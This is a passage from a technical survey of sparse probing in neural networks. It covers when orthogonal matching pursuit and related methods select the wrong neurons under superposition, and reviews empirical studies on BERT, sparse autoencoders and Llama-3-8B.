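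$$c > \frac{1}{\sqrt r}$$

The threshold is 0.25 for $r = 16$ and 0.10 for $r = 100$.

With $r = 16$ and $c = 0.5$, the decoy alone explains 25% of the concept's variance. Three neurons that carry the concept, and share nothing else, together explain

$$\frac{k}{k + r - 1} = \frac{3}{18}$$

or 17%. It takes five of them to match the decoy. The best set of three consists of the decoy and two true carriers, which explain 32%, so an exhaustive search over all sets of three would select the decoy too. This is therefore an identification error.

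Related concepts are the obvious source of such decoys. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts overlap in a model because they are related.

Interference can help recover a feature, as in the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ plus interference from the other features. When features are sparse and nearly uncorrelated, the interference is roughly uncorrelated with $f_i$. But if the features vary along no more directions than the hidden layer has dimensions, the best linear autoencoder makes the interference exactly equal to $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$. The reading then equals $f_i$, even if $\|w_i\|^2$ is 0.3 for "Christmas" and other words supply 70% of its reading.

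A training penalty on large weights favours this arrangement because its total squared weight only has to be about the number of hidden dimensions. Making each feature readable on its own would require a larger total, about the number of features. The hidden layer in these autoencoders is linear, so the result applies to directions rather than neurons, but it is still a reason not to expect a trained network to separate the evidence for related concepts.

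### Interference that does not average out

The design conditions don't rule out the dilution error. In the example with $r = 16$ and $c = 0.5$, the three carriers have a correlation of 1/16 with each other and 1/8 with the decoy, so the mutual coherence of these four neurons is 0.125, well below the limit of 0.2 for $k = 3$. If the concept were a weighted sum of the three carriers, OMP would find them. It fails because the carriers leave 83% of the concept's variance unexplained, which counts as noise in the theorems.

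When the label and every column are scaled to length one, the unexplained part of the label has an inner product of 0.42 with the decoy, and more data doesn't reduce it. If the unexplained part were independent Gaussian noise, its largest inner product with any of 16,384 columns would be about 0.04 for 10,000 inputs, and would shrink with more inputs.

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) makes the same distinction between spurious correlations, which arise by chance, and *endogeneity*, a genuine correlation between a predictor and the error term. A common cause is a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. The other features have a similar role in a sparse probe, since they drive the neurons and are also part of the error term.

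This happens even when all features are independent. If one neuron carries the concept and 15 other features, the least-squares prediction from that neuron includes a little of all 15, and so does the error. The error then has an inner product of 0.06 with a neuron that tracks one of the 15, and 0.24 with a neuron that tracks their sum.

Fan and Liao (2012), in *Endogeneity in High Dimensions*, prove that if even one column correlates with the error, a broad class of penalised least-squares methods, including the Lasso, can't both estimate the true weights accurately and reliably exclude every irrelevant column. This is true even if the correlated column is irrelevant to the outcome.

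They also ran a simulation with 200 observations and 50 variables, five of which mattered. With light penalties, the method selected all five but also an average of 35 to 38 irrelevant variables. The heaviest penalty reduced the irrelevant variables to 2.6 but missed more than one of the five that mattered. The example is extreme, since each irrelevant variable's correlation with the noise works out to about 0.96.

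Even with endogeneity, selection can find the right support if changing the weights of the true columns can absorb the error's correlations, though the weights will then be wrong. *High-dimensional sliced inverse regression with endogeneity* (2024) notes this for a related method.

Interference also isn't Gaussian. If a neuron carries 15 other features, each active on 1% of inputs, the interference is exactly zero on 86% of inputs and large on the rest. This matters less than the dependence, because OMP uses inner products over thousands of inputs, which are nearly Gaussian unless the features are extremely rare.

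### Which guarantees survive

The minimum-weight theorem of Cai and Wang, its sharper version by Amiraz and colleagues, and the average-case theorem of Fletcher and Rangan all assume that the noise is independent of the design, so none applies when the noise is interference.

A model with noise in the columns looks more promising, since one could treat each neuron as a clean signal plus interference. Chen and Caramanis (2012), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Noisy and Missing Data*, prove that a simple variant of OMP can find the support in such a model without knowing anything about the noise statistics. But their proof requires the entries of the clean matrix to be independent of one another, and the entries of the noise matrix as well. Superposition violates both requirements, because neurons that carry the same concept have the same clean signal and one interfering feature can enter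 many columns.

Chen and Caramanis report that their algorithm also did well in simulations with correlated columns, a case their proof doesn't cover. But *Sparse Recovery with Linear and Nonlinear Observations* (2014) tested an OMP variant designed for noisy columns and found that correlation between columns hurt its performance much more than the noise did.

Deterministic guarantees survive, because they depend only on the size of the noise or on its inner products with the columns, wherever it comes from. The proof of the exact recovery condition extends to this case in a few lines. Let $\varepsilon$ be what remains of the label after the best least-squares fit on the true support $S$, which makes it perpendicular to every column in $S$. As long as OMP has picked only members of $S$, its residual is $r_S + \varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is a combination of columns in $S$. The true neurons'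 scores don't depend on $\varepsilon$. A decoy's score is at most $M$ times the best true score, plus its own inner product with $\varepsilon$. If $\tau$ is the largest such inner product, the next pick is correct whenever

$$\tau < (1 - M)\,\max_{i \in S} |x_i^\top r_S|$$

In the dilution example, $M$ is 1/3 and the best true score is 0.25, so the right-hand side is 0.17, while $\tau$ is 0.42. If we vary $c$, the condition holds exactly when $c$ is below 0.25, the same threshold as before.

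Wen and colleagues prove a version that uses restricted isometry constants and also allows the noise to correlate with the true columns. If Mo's condition holds and no column's inner product with the noise exceeds $\epsilon$, OMP succeeds when every nonzero weight is above a minimum proportional to $\epsilon$. For perfectly uncorrelated neurons, that minimum is $2(1+\sqrt k)\,\epsilon$, or $5.5\epsilon$ for $k = 3$, and it rises as the restricted isometry constants grow. They also show that weights below $2\epsilon$ are not enough in the worst case. With $\epsilon = 0.42$ and $k = 3$, the minimum would be 2.3. No weight can exceed 1 when the label has length one and the neurons are uncorrelated, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this example.

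### Yes-or-no labels

The theorems also assume that the expected label is a weighted sum of activations, but most concepts are either present or absent. Fitting such labels by least squares can still be reasonable, because it gives the same direction as *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), a classifier that models the two classes as Gaussian distributions with the same shape and different centres.

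To see why, let $\pi$ be the fraction of inputs with the concept, $\delta$ the difference between the two classes' average activations, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of activations within a class. The covariance over all inputs is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$. Least squares multiplies $\delta$ by the inverse of this matrix, and LDA multiplies it by $\Sigma^{-1}$. The extra term changes only the length of the result, so the two methods weight the neurons in the same proportions. The share of variance explained is

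$$R^2 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)D^2}{1+\pi(1-\pi)D^2}, \qquad D^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $D$ is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. Since $R^2$ rises with $D$, the set of $k$ neurons with the smallest squared error is also the set with which LDA separates the classes best.

When activations are far from Gaussian, the neuron most correlated with the label may not be the best classifier. Suppose half the inputs contain the concept. Neuron A is 0 when the concept is absent, and 1 or 9 with equal probability when it is present. Neuron B is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 on 90% of the inputs with the concept and 10% of those without. Neuron A classifies every input correctly, but its correlation with the label is only 0.66 because its activations vary so much when the concept is present. Neuron B has a correlation of 0.80, so OMP picks it first.

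Logistic regression is the usual remedy, since it predicts a probability and doesn't penalise very confident correct predictions. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of OMP for general losses. For logistic loss, the residual is the label (now 0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. Each round adds the column with the largest inner product with this residual, then refits a logistic regression on all the chosen columns.

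Logistic OMP still picks neuron B first. Before any neuron is in the model, every input has the same predicted probability, so the residual is the centred label. Forward selection, which refits for every candidate, would choose neuron A first.

Elenberg and colleagues prove a guarantee about fit. It requires *restricted strong convexity*, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least some positive amount, $\kappa_1$, between any two sparse weight vectors that differ in only a few entries. If the curvature is also never more than $\kappa_2$, then $k$ rounds of OMP achieve at least a fraction

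$$1 - e^{-\kappa_1/\kappa_2}$$

of the improvement in log-likelihood that the best $k$ columns would give. This is 63% at most, and 10% if the curvature varies tenfold. The guarantee needs no true support and no assumptions about noise, but it also doesn't say whether the chosen neurons are the right ones.

Logistic loss can lose its curvature when a probe works well. An input with predicted probability $\hat p$ contributes curvature in proportion to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 when $\hat p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $\hat p$ is 0.99. If some neurons separate the classes perfectly, the best weights are infinite and $\kappa_1$ falls to zero. A penalty on the squared weights prevents this, but the guaranteed fraction is small if the penalty is weak.

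*Group Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Logistic Regression* (Lozano, Swirszcz and Abe, 2011) gives conditions under which logistic OMP identifies the correct variables or groups of variables. Elenberg and colleagues point out that the paper's guarantee for the weights relies on a condition known to hold only for low-coherence designs.

*On Learning Discrete Graphical Models Using Greedy Methods* (Jalali, Johnson and Ravikumar, 2011) presents a greedy algorithm that doesn't require low coherence. It adds the variable that most reduces the loss, then removes any earlier choice that has become nearly useless. This backward step would fix the search error in the three-neuron example with $c = 0.6$, because the decoy's weight falls to zero once both true neurons are in the model.

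Jalali and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the exact support for general losses, including logistic loss, under restricted strong convexity, an upper limit on the curvature and a minimum weight. That minimum is proportional to the largest entry of the loss's gradient at the true weights. For logistic loss, this entry is the largest average product between a column and the error in the predicted probabilities. They assume that the gradient is zero on average, leaving only sampling noise, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With interference, the error correlates with some columns however large $n$ is. Switching to logistic loss therefore accommodates two-valued labels but doesn't remove this endogeneity.

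The constants are also large. Even with perfectly uniform curvature, the minimum weight for $k = 3$ is 88 times the largest gradient entry divided by the curvature.

### Choosing the negative examples

A decoy's correlation with the concept depends on the dataset, which the researcher usually builds. Return to the probe for politicians' names that Gurnee and colleagues discuss. Let half the inputs be politicians' names, and let a fraction $q$ of the negative examples be names of other people. A neuron that outputs 1 for any person's name and 0 otherwise has a correlation with the label of

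$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q}}$$

This is 0.98 if only 2% of the negatives are names, 0.58 if half are, and 0.23 if 90% are.

Balancing the classes also reduces dilution. For example, a polysemantic neuron might carry the politician feature and 15 unrelated ones, each active on 1% of inputs with equal strength. In ordinary text, where politicians' names might also make up 1% of inputs, the neuron's correlation with the label is 0.25. In the balanced dataset, the correlation rises to 0.79 because the politician feature varies far more than the others. The person neuron then scores higher than this neuron only if fewer than 23% of the negatives are other people's names.

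If all the negative examples are people's names, the probe won't select the person neuron, because its activation never varies. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the probe then can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general, which would also respond to "The Democratic Party". If no negative example is political, the political-content neuron has a correlation of 1 with the label.

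Splitting the negatives evenly between other people's names and political phrases that aren't names lowers each decoy's correlation with the label to 0.58, so OMP now correctly starts with the politician neuron. However, the two decoys, the person neuron and the political neuron, together predict the label perfectly, because both fire on every politician and exactly one of them fires on each negative. An exact search for the best pair would return the decoys and leave out the politician neuron, so greedy selection does better here only because it misses the best pair. If the negatives are split equally among ordinary words, other people's names and political phrases, the two decoys still explain 80% of the variance, compared with 73% for the politician neuron paired with either decoy.

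A dataset can also fail to show what else a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of academic papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. In all the text they examined, less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among non-title tokens that they barely affected the averages.

Suppose a neuron fires on titles, which make up one token in 10,000, and on something unrelated, which makes up two in 10,000. A dataset with 1,000 random negatives has an 82% chance of containing no examples of the unrelated trigger. The neuron would then look like a perfect title detector, although two thirds of its activations in ordinary text have nothing to do with titles.

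## Do probes pick the wrong units in practice?

In a toy example, we know the right neurons and can check whether a probe finds them. Nobody knows the right neurons for a concept in a trained language model, so researchers have looked for errors indirectly. Some compared the units a probe chose with those chosen by a better search or a different method. Others intervened to test whether the chosen units respond to the concept or affect what the model does. None of the language-model studies below used orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), but several used closely related methods.

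### Greedy selection in BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used greedy selection to predict grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in 36 languages. They selected from the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT's word representations. These dimensions, like those in the other BERT studies below, are coordinates of a layer's output and not neurons in the sense used here.

Their probe fits one multivariate Gaussian to the representations for each value of the attribute, for example one for past-tense verbs and one for present-tense verbs. Deleting a dimension's entries from the means and covariance matrices gives the probe for the remaining dimensions. The dimensions are chosen by greedy forward selection rather than OMP, and each step adds the dimension that most improves the likelihood of held-out labels.

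On average, 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information, and adding more gave diminishing returns. In English, two dimensions largely separated past from present tense.

Even if the greedy search was poor, 35 is an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed to reach the same performance, because the best set of 35 does at least as well as the greedy set. But the study had no better search to compare with, and it didn't test whether these 35 dimensions are the ones that carry the attribute.

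The Gaussian probe can also select dimensions that OMP would skip. Suppose a dimension has a mean of zero in both classes but a variance of 1 in one class and 9 in the other. Its correlation with the label is zero, so OMP would never pick it first. The Gaussian probe can classify about 74% of inputs correctly from this dimension alone, by checking whether the activation is far from zero. Two greedy methods can therefore select different dimensions because their probes use different statistics, even if neither makes a search error.

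### Separating the classifier from the selection

Researchers usually judge a selection of neurons by the accuracy of the probe that made it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this accuracy also depends on the quality of the classifier. A good classifier can do well with badly chosen dimensions, and a poor one can do badly even with well-chosen dimensions.

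They separated the two by pairing each classifier with rankings from other methods. One ranking came from the greedy Gaussian probe, and another from the sizes of the weights in a linear classifier trained on all 768 dimensions. A third, called Probeless, used the difference between the class means and needed no classifier. They also tried each ranking in reverse and one random ranking. They tested all of these with both the Gaussian and the linear classifier, on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

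In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of dimensions. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best dimensions. In other cases the linear classifier had this advantage, because the Gaussian classifier fitted the data badly.

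The Gaussian classifier also seemed to memorise more. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict it, which they could do only by memorising words. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control was always smaller for the Gaussian classifier.

Holding the classifier fixed gives a fairer comparison of the selections. The linear classifier did better with the greedy Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights when it used few dimensions, but worse when it used more.

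A small example suggests why weights are a poor guide for choosing small sets of units. The target is again $2a + b$, but now ten units are near-copies of $a$ and one tracks $b$. A linear probe with a light penalty on squared weights spreads the weight of 2 over the ten copies, so each gets about 0.2, while the unit for $b$ gets about 1. Ranking by weight puts the unit for $b$ first, although it explains only 20% of the variance and any copy of $a$ explains 80%. A greedy method would start with a copy of $a$. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had suspected that correlated dimensions would affect ranking by weight in this way.

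Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why the greedy ranking falls behind later. As the set grows, greedy selection leaves more combinations untried. The Gaussian probe also undervalues informative dimensions whose activations aren't Gaussian. Only the first is search error, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Greedy selection with approximate scores

Greedy selection can also pick the wrong neurons because its scores are inaccurate. This is a risk when researchers estimate the scores instead of retraining a probe for every candidate.

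In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) trained one linear probe to work with any subset of dimensions. They repeatedly drew a random subset, set all other dimensions to zero and updated the same weights. Greedy selection could then use this probe to score any candidate set without retraining.

They measured how much this shortcut hurts performance on six attributes, each in a different language, by comparing the shared probe with one retrained for each subset. They scored each probe by the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that it removed. For random sets of 10 dimensions, the retrained probe removed 10% on average and the better version of the shared probe removed 4%. The figures were 36% and 21% for sets of 50, and 79% and 77% for sets of 500.

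The scores are therefore least accurate for small sets, which are the sets a sparse probe has to compare. If the shared probe underestimated every set by the same proportion, greedy selection would still choose the same dimensions. But it may underestimate some sets more than others, and we can't tell from the averages whether it does.

The Gaussian probe's average score over all 29 combinations of language and attribute was below zero for random sets of 50 dimensions, meaning it predicted worse than the frequency of each value alone. With all 768 dimensions, the score was far lower. Adding dimensions can't remove information, so the drop must come from the probe fitting the data badly. The Gaussian probe did much better on the sets greedy selection chose, and for small sets it was about as good as the shared probe.

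### Searching for the best set

Measuring search error directly requires the best set of $k$ neurons, or something close to it. Gurnee and colleagues tried to find this set with *optimal sparse probing*, which uses a technique called cutting planes to avoid checking every set.

The idea is easiest to see for squared error with a penalty on the squared weights. Let $s_j$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is in the support and 0 if it isn't, and let $c(s)$ be the smallest penalised error that a probe with this support can reach. A standard duality argument gives

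$$c(s) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[\alpha^\top y - \tfrac12\|\alpha\|^2 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j s_j\,(x_j^\top \alpha)^2\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ has one entry per input and $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. For any fixed $\alpha$, the expression in brackets is linear in $s$, and it can't exceed $c(s)$. Each $\alpha$ therefore gives a lower bound, or *cut*, on the error of every possible support. The method works as follows.

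1. Fit a probe on some trial support. The fit gives an error and a value of $\alpha$, and so a cut.
2. Find the support of size $k$ whose error could be lowest, given all the cuts so far.
3. Fit a probe on that support and add the new cut.
4. Stop when the lowest error that the cuts allow equals the lowest error found. No other support can then do better.

For squared error, the best $\alpha$ is the residual, so $x_j^\top\alpha$ is the inner product that OMP uses to score neuron $j$. OMP uses these scores to choose which neuron to add, and never removes it. The cutting-plane method uses the same scores to bound the error of every set of neurons it could select, so it can drop earlier choices and prove that it has found the best set. Gurnee and colleagues used a support vector machine, which has a different error function, but the argument is similar.

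They compared this method with one-shot scores, training a logistic regression on the neurons each one chose. The table gives the regression's F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| Selection method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
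| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of a Lasso-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

The table doesn't include OMP, but the F-statistic row shows how well a probe does if it takes all $k$ neurons from OMP's first round and ignores the correlations between them. The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. With two classes it equals $(n-2)\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the neuron's correlation with the label, so it ranks neurons in the same order as the first round of OMP.

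Optimal sparse probing beat the crudest form of selection by an average of only 0.009 F1 at $k = 3$ and 0.012 at $k = 8$. The gap for OMP would probably have been smaller because it takes correlations into account, though nobody has checked.

These averages could hide large errors on a few concepts. A mean gap of 0.009 could come from a gap of 0.09 on a tenth of the concepts and no gap on the others.

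The "optimal" method also wasn't optimal here. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 60 seconds per problem, and it often ran out of time, especially at larger $k$. The proof of optimality applies to the penalised error on the training data, and they often had to set the penalty fairly high to make the method converge. It also chose from only 50 pre-filtered neurons, compared with 1,024 for the other methods. At $k = 8$, it did slightly worse than ranking neurons by the weights of a Lasso-penalised probe. The best set of neurons might therefore do better than the table suggests.

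Filtering by class means changes which errors a search can make. The filter would almost certainly have removed the neuron that tracked only $f_2$ in the earlier example of identification error, because that neuron has the same average activation with and without the concept. Removing neurons that only cancel interference also loses any improvement in prediction they would bring. The filter doesn't remove neurons for related concepts, which can have large differences in class means.

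Methods with nearly equal F1 scores may also have chosen different neurons, because many sets of neurons can predict a feature almost equally well when it is spread across neurons or when some neurons are near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier may leave out important neurons that are redundant on the probing dataset. They suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest.

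### Do different methods choose the same dimensions?

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) applied six methods to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three language models with 768 dimensions per layer. They measured how many of the top 10, 30 and 50 dimensions each pair of methods shared.

For parts of speech in BERT, some pairs of selection methods agreed well, but most agreed much less. The difference in class means shared up to 66% of its top dimensions with an elastic-net linear probe, which in turn shared up to 64% with a Lasso probe. On average, the difference in class means shared about 40% of its choices with another method, and the greedy Gaussian probe shared about 16%. Random sets would share about 4%.

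Accuracy barely reflected these differences. Fan and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the top 30 dimensions from each of several methods. It reached 95% accuracy with the dimensions from a linear probe with a squared-weight penalty, and 92% with those from the difference in class means. Yet that probe shared at most 29% of its choices with any other method. With 100 dimensions, even random choices gave 92%, compared with 50% for guessing, since the two classes were the same size.

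Sets of dimensions that mostly differ can therefore predict a part of speech almost equally well. Either some methods select dimensions that don't carry the concept, or many more dimensions carry it than any method selects, and we can't determine which from the overlap between the sets.

Fan and colleagues propose judging a method by how well its rankings agree with those of other methods, on the theory that dimensions found by several methods are more informative. By that standard, the greedy Gaussian probe was the worst of the six, though they acknowledge that a method can score poorly because the others have similar rankings. Greedy selection should also disagree with one-shot rankings when units are redundant, because it skips near-copies. That makes its list of units that carry the concept incomplete, but not wrong. Redundancy can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because the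 Lasso also avoids redundant dimensions and it agreed fairly well with the class means.

Another test is to compare the dimensions selected for the same attribute in different languages. If chance correlations in a dataset determined the selection, separate datasets should give unrelated selections. Antverg and Belinkov ranked dimensions by the difference in class means and found that the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 dimensions, compared with 13 expected by chance. The greedy Gaussian probe's selections were rarely this consistent.

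Stańczak and colleagues also selected greedily, but with their shared linear probe. The top 30 dimensions for number overlapped more than expected by chance among English, Portuguese, Polish, Russian and Arabic. Greedy selection can therefore give repeatable results, which suggests that the Gaussian probe may have caused some of the earlier inconsistency. However, the comparison is rough because the studies measured overlap differently. Repeatable selections can also be wrong, since a probe could select a unit for a related concept in every language.

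### Greedy selection among autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a different set of units to choose from. Researchers call an SAE's hidden units *latents*, and hope that each one matches a single concept. But a concept may be split across several latents, so choosing the right ones is still a problem.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues developed a greedy method for this called *fully-binary matching pursuit*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were 312 attributes of birds, such as "striped breast", and 80 types of object in everyday scenes. The method treats each latent as either on or off for each image, and works as follows.

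1. Start with all the images that have the concept.
2. Score each latent by how well the images that turn it on match the ones that remain.
3. Add the latent with the best score, and remove the images that turn it on.
4. Repeat until a new latent no longer improves the overall F1 or the set reaches its maximum size, usually three.

The method predicts that the concept is present if any chosen latent is on. As in OMP, a near-copy of a chosen latent scores badly in the next round, because the images it would explain have already been removed. Unlike OMP, the method has no weights, so one latent can't cancel interference in another. This rules out one kind of identification error, where a probe includes a unit only to subtract it.

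Search error is still possible. Suppose images 1 to 8 contain a concept. Latent A is on for images 1 to 4, latent B for images 5 to 8, and latent C for images 2 to 7 and two images without the concept. A and B together match the concept perfectly. But C has an F1 of 0.75, while A and B have 0.67 each, so a greedy search that uses F1 picks C first. After the search adds A or B, the pair has an F1 of 0.82.

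Klotz and colleagues reduce this problem by using a score that gives more weight to precision. The $F_\beta$ score is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. With $\beta = 0.5$, C still scores 0.75 but A and B score 0.83, so the search finds the right pair. In their experiments, this value of $\beta$ tended to give the best matches.

For every type of SAE, the greedy method matched the labels better than the single best latent did. It also did better than ranking latents once and keeping the top $k$. For one SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on the everyday scenes, the greedy method's F1 was 0.40 above that of an untrained SAE when it could use up to ten latents, while the one-shot ranking's was 0.16 above. Part of this gap comes from the stopping rule, because the greedy method can stop early while the ranking must use all ten latents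 and so includes their false positives.

Klotz and colleagues also tried a version of OMP that uses the latents' actual activations but allows no negative weights. On the everyday scenes with CLIP, it was competitive with the binary method for small and medium SAEs but did worse for the largest. On the bird attributes, it barely improved on an untrained SAE. This comparison favours the binary method because it measures success by F1 on latents that are either on or off, which is close to what that method optimises. Antverg and Belinkov's warning about judging a selection by its own classifier applies here too.

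### Changing one attribute of an image

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The final set has 2,933 pairs of bird images, in which one attribute replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scene images, in which one type of object disappears.

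If the selected latents carry the concept, they should turn on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. The score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. This tests for identification error, because a latent that only correlates with the attribute shouldn't react to the edit. The score was close to zero for both untrained SAEs and random activations.

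Larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less correctly to edits. For one common type of SAE on the bird images, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while the correctness of the response peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, the response got worse in the largest SAEs for three of the four types, although the match had improved or levelled off.

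The pattern didn't always hold. The fourth type, which learns nested sets of latents, kept improving up to 2,048 latents on the scenes. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the declines on the scenes were mild, and the nested type responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

One reason to distrust matches in large SAEs is that searching more candidates produces more accidental matches. The match scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with the number of latents. Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline, but subtracting an average doesn't remove the accidental choices.

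Some latents probably also fail the test because they respond to a related concept instead of the labeled one. One latent matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all about tennis, and one of them contained no visible ball. A latent for tennis would stay active after an edit removed the ball, so it would fail the test despite matching the label well.

A low score can reflect a bad edit as well as a bad selection, because the edits aren't perfect. Klotz and colleagues reviewed every scene pair by hand, but they reviewed only the bird pairs that an automatic check had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check. The latents also weren't fully specific, since those matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone still changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

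### Changing the selected units

Editing an image tests whether units respond to a concept, but not whether the model uses them. Researchers test that by changing the units and watching the output.

Antverg and Belinkov did this for the dimensions that their rankings selected. In most cases, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero without changing any predictions. They then shifted the selected dimensions from the average for one value of an attribute towards the average for another, for example from present to past tense. They counted this as a success if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes".

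The greedy ranking did worst on this test, although it had been the best for small probes. Its success rate was the lowest or tied for lowest in eight of the nine cases (English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each in three layers). The table gives averages over the nine cases, at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping.

| Ranking | Average success rate | Average number of dimensions shifted |
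|---|---|---|
| Difference in class means | 36% | 44 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 32% | 79 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 25% | 96 |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the dimensions that best predict an attribute overlap with the ones the model uses, but are not the same. This is evidence against treating the units a greedy probe selects as the variables the model uses.

But the test is biased toward the ranking by class means. The intervention shifts each dimension in proportion to the difference between its class means, so this ranking selects the dimensions that will move furthest. A dimension that the greedy probe chose for its variance, or because it cancels interference, might not move at all.

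Redundancy could also explain part of the gap. If the model uses ten neurons that carry nearly the same signal and a greedy probe selects one, shifting that neuron leaves the other nine unchanged. The probe would then have selected a correct neuron, but shifting it alone would not be enough to change the output.

More recent work on larger models has also found a gap between how well neurons predict a concept and how well they control behaviour. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied how Llama-3-8B classifies 60 statements from a personality questionnaire into five traits, such as extraversion. They scored each neuron by how well its input, just before the nonlinearity, ranked statements about one trait above the rest. They then pushed the neurons for one trait to very high values and those for another to very low ones.

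For some traits, changing the top 30% of neurons for the trait in layer 16 made a linear probe that read the trait from that layer's output switch to the intended answer in more than 80% of cases. The model's own answers were harder to change. Even changing the top 30% of neurons across all layers produced the intended switch at most about half the time, and the model often switched to a third trait instead.

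An intervention on 30% of the neurons can't show that any particular neuron matters, and 60 statements is a small sample. Still, when Harada and Hamada changed only the neurons in layer 16, the model almost never gave the intended answer, even though the intervention had easily changed the probe's output there.

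## Do the guarantees work better for recovering features than for selecting neurons?

OMP can also search for the features active on a single input, given its activation vector $x$. The candidate columns are then the feature directions in $W$, $k$ is the number of active features, and a decoy is any inactive feature.

Most of the theorems' assumptions are easier to accept for recovering features. Recovery requires only that few features are active on each input, which is the kind of sparsity that superposition relies on. The other features no longer count as noise, because each has its own column in $W$. If $W$ is complete and the activation is exactly the sum $Wf$, there is no noise. The design condition is hard to meet, because a layer with more features than neurons must have overlapping feature directions.

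### The overlap that superposition forces

The matrix $G = W^\top W$ lists the overlap between every pair of directions, with ones on its diagonal if the directions have length one. Its eigenvalues add up to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $G$, is at least $m^2/d$. Subtracting the $m$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $m(m-d)/d$, the bound on total squared overlap that Shi and colleagues give. Dividing by the $m(m-1)$ entries off the diagonal and taking the square root gives the earlier lower limit on the largest overlap, $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$, known as the *Welch bound*. For 512 neurons and 4,096 features, it is 0.041, so the coherence condition, $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, allows at most 12 active features. Directions reach the bound only if every pair overlaps equally, which isn't possible for every $d$ and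 $m$, so the real limit on the number of active features may be lower.

Adding features hardly changes this. As $m$ grows, the bound rises only to $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.044, which still allows 11 active features. The width of the layer matters much more. The coherence guarantee covers at most about $\sqrt d/2$ active features, so doubling that number takes four times as many neurons.

Random directions do much worse. Their largest overlap is slightly below $2\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$, which is 0.25 here, and a more exact calculation gives 0.23. At that overlap, coherence guarantees recovery of only two active features.

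The same threshold determines whether coherence can guarantee a single right answer. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) restates a classical theorem that if $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$, no activation has two different explanations with $k$ or fewer features. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. But the matrix of overlaps between any $2k$ directions has no eigenvalue below $1-(2k-1)\mu$, which is positive under this condition, so no such combination exists.

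The restricted isometry property (RIP) has a similar limit. Let $q$ be the average squared overlap between two directions, which is at least 0.0017 here by the Welch argument. Some set of $k+1$ directions must have an average at least that high. For that set, the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix have a mean of one and a mean squared deviation of at least $kq$, so $\delta_{k+1} \ge \sqrt{kq}$. Mo's theorem requires $\delta_{k+1} < 1/\sqrt{k+1}$, which is possible only if

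$$k(k+1)\,q < 1$$

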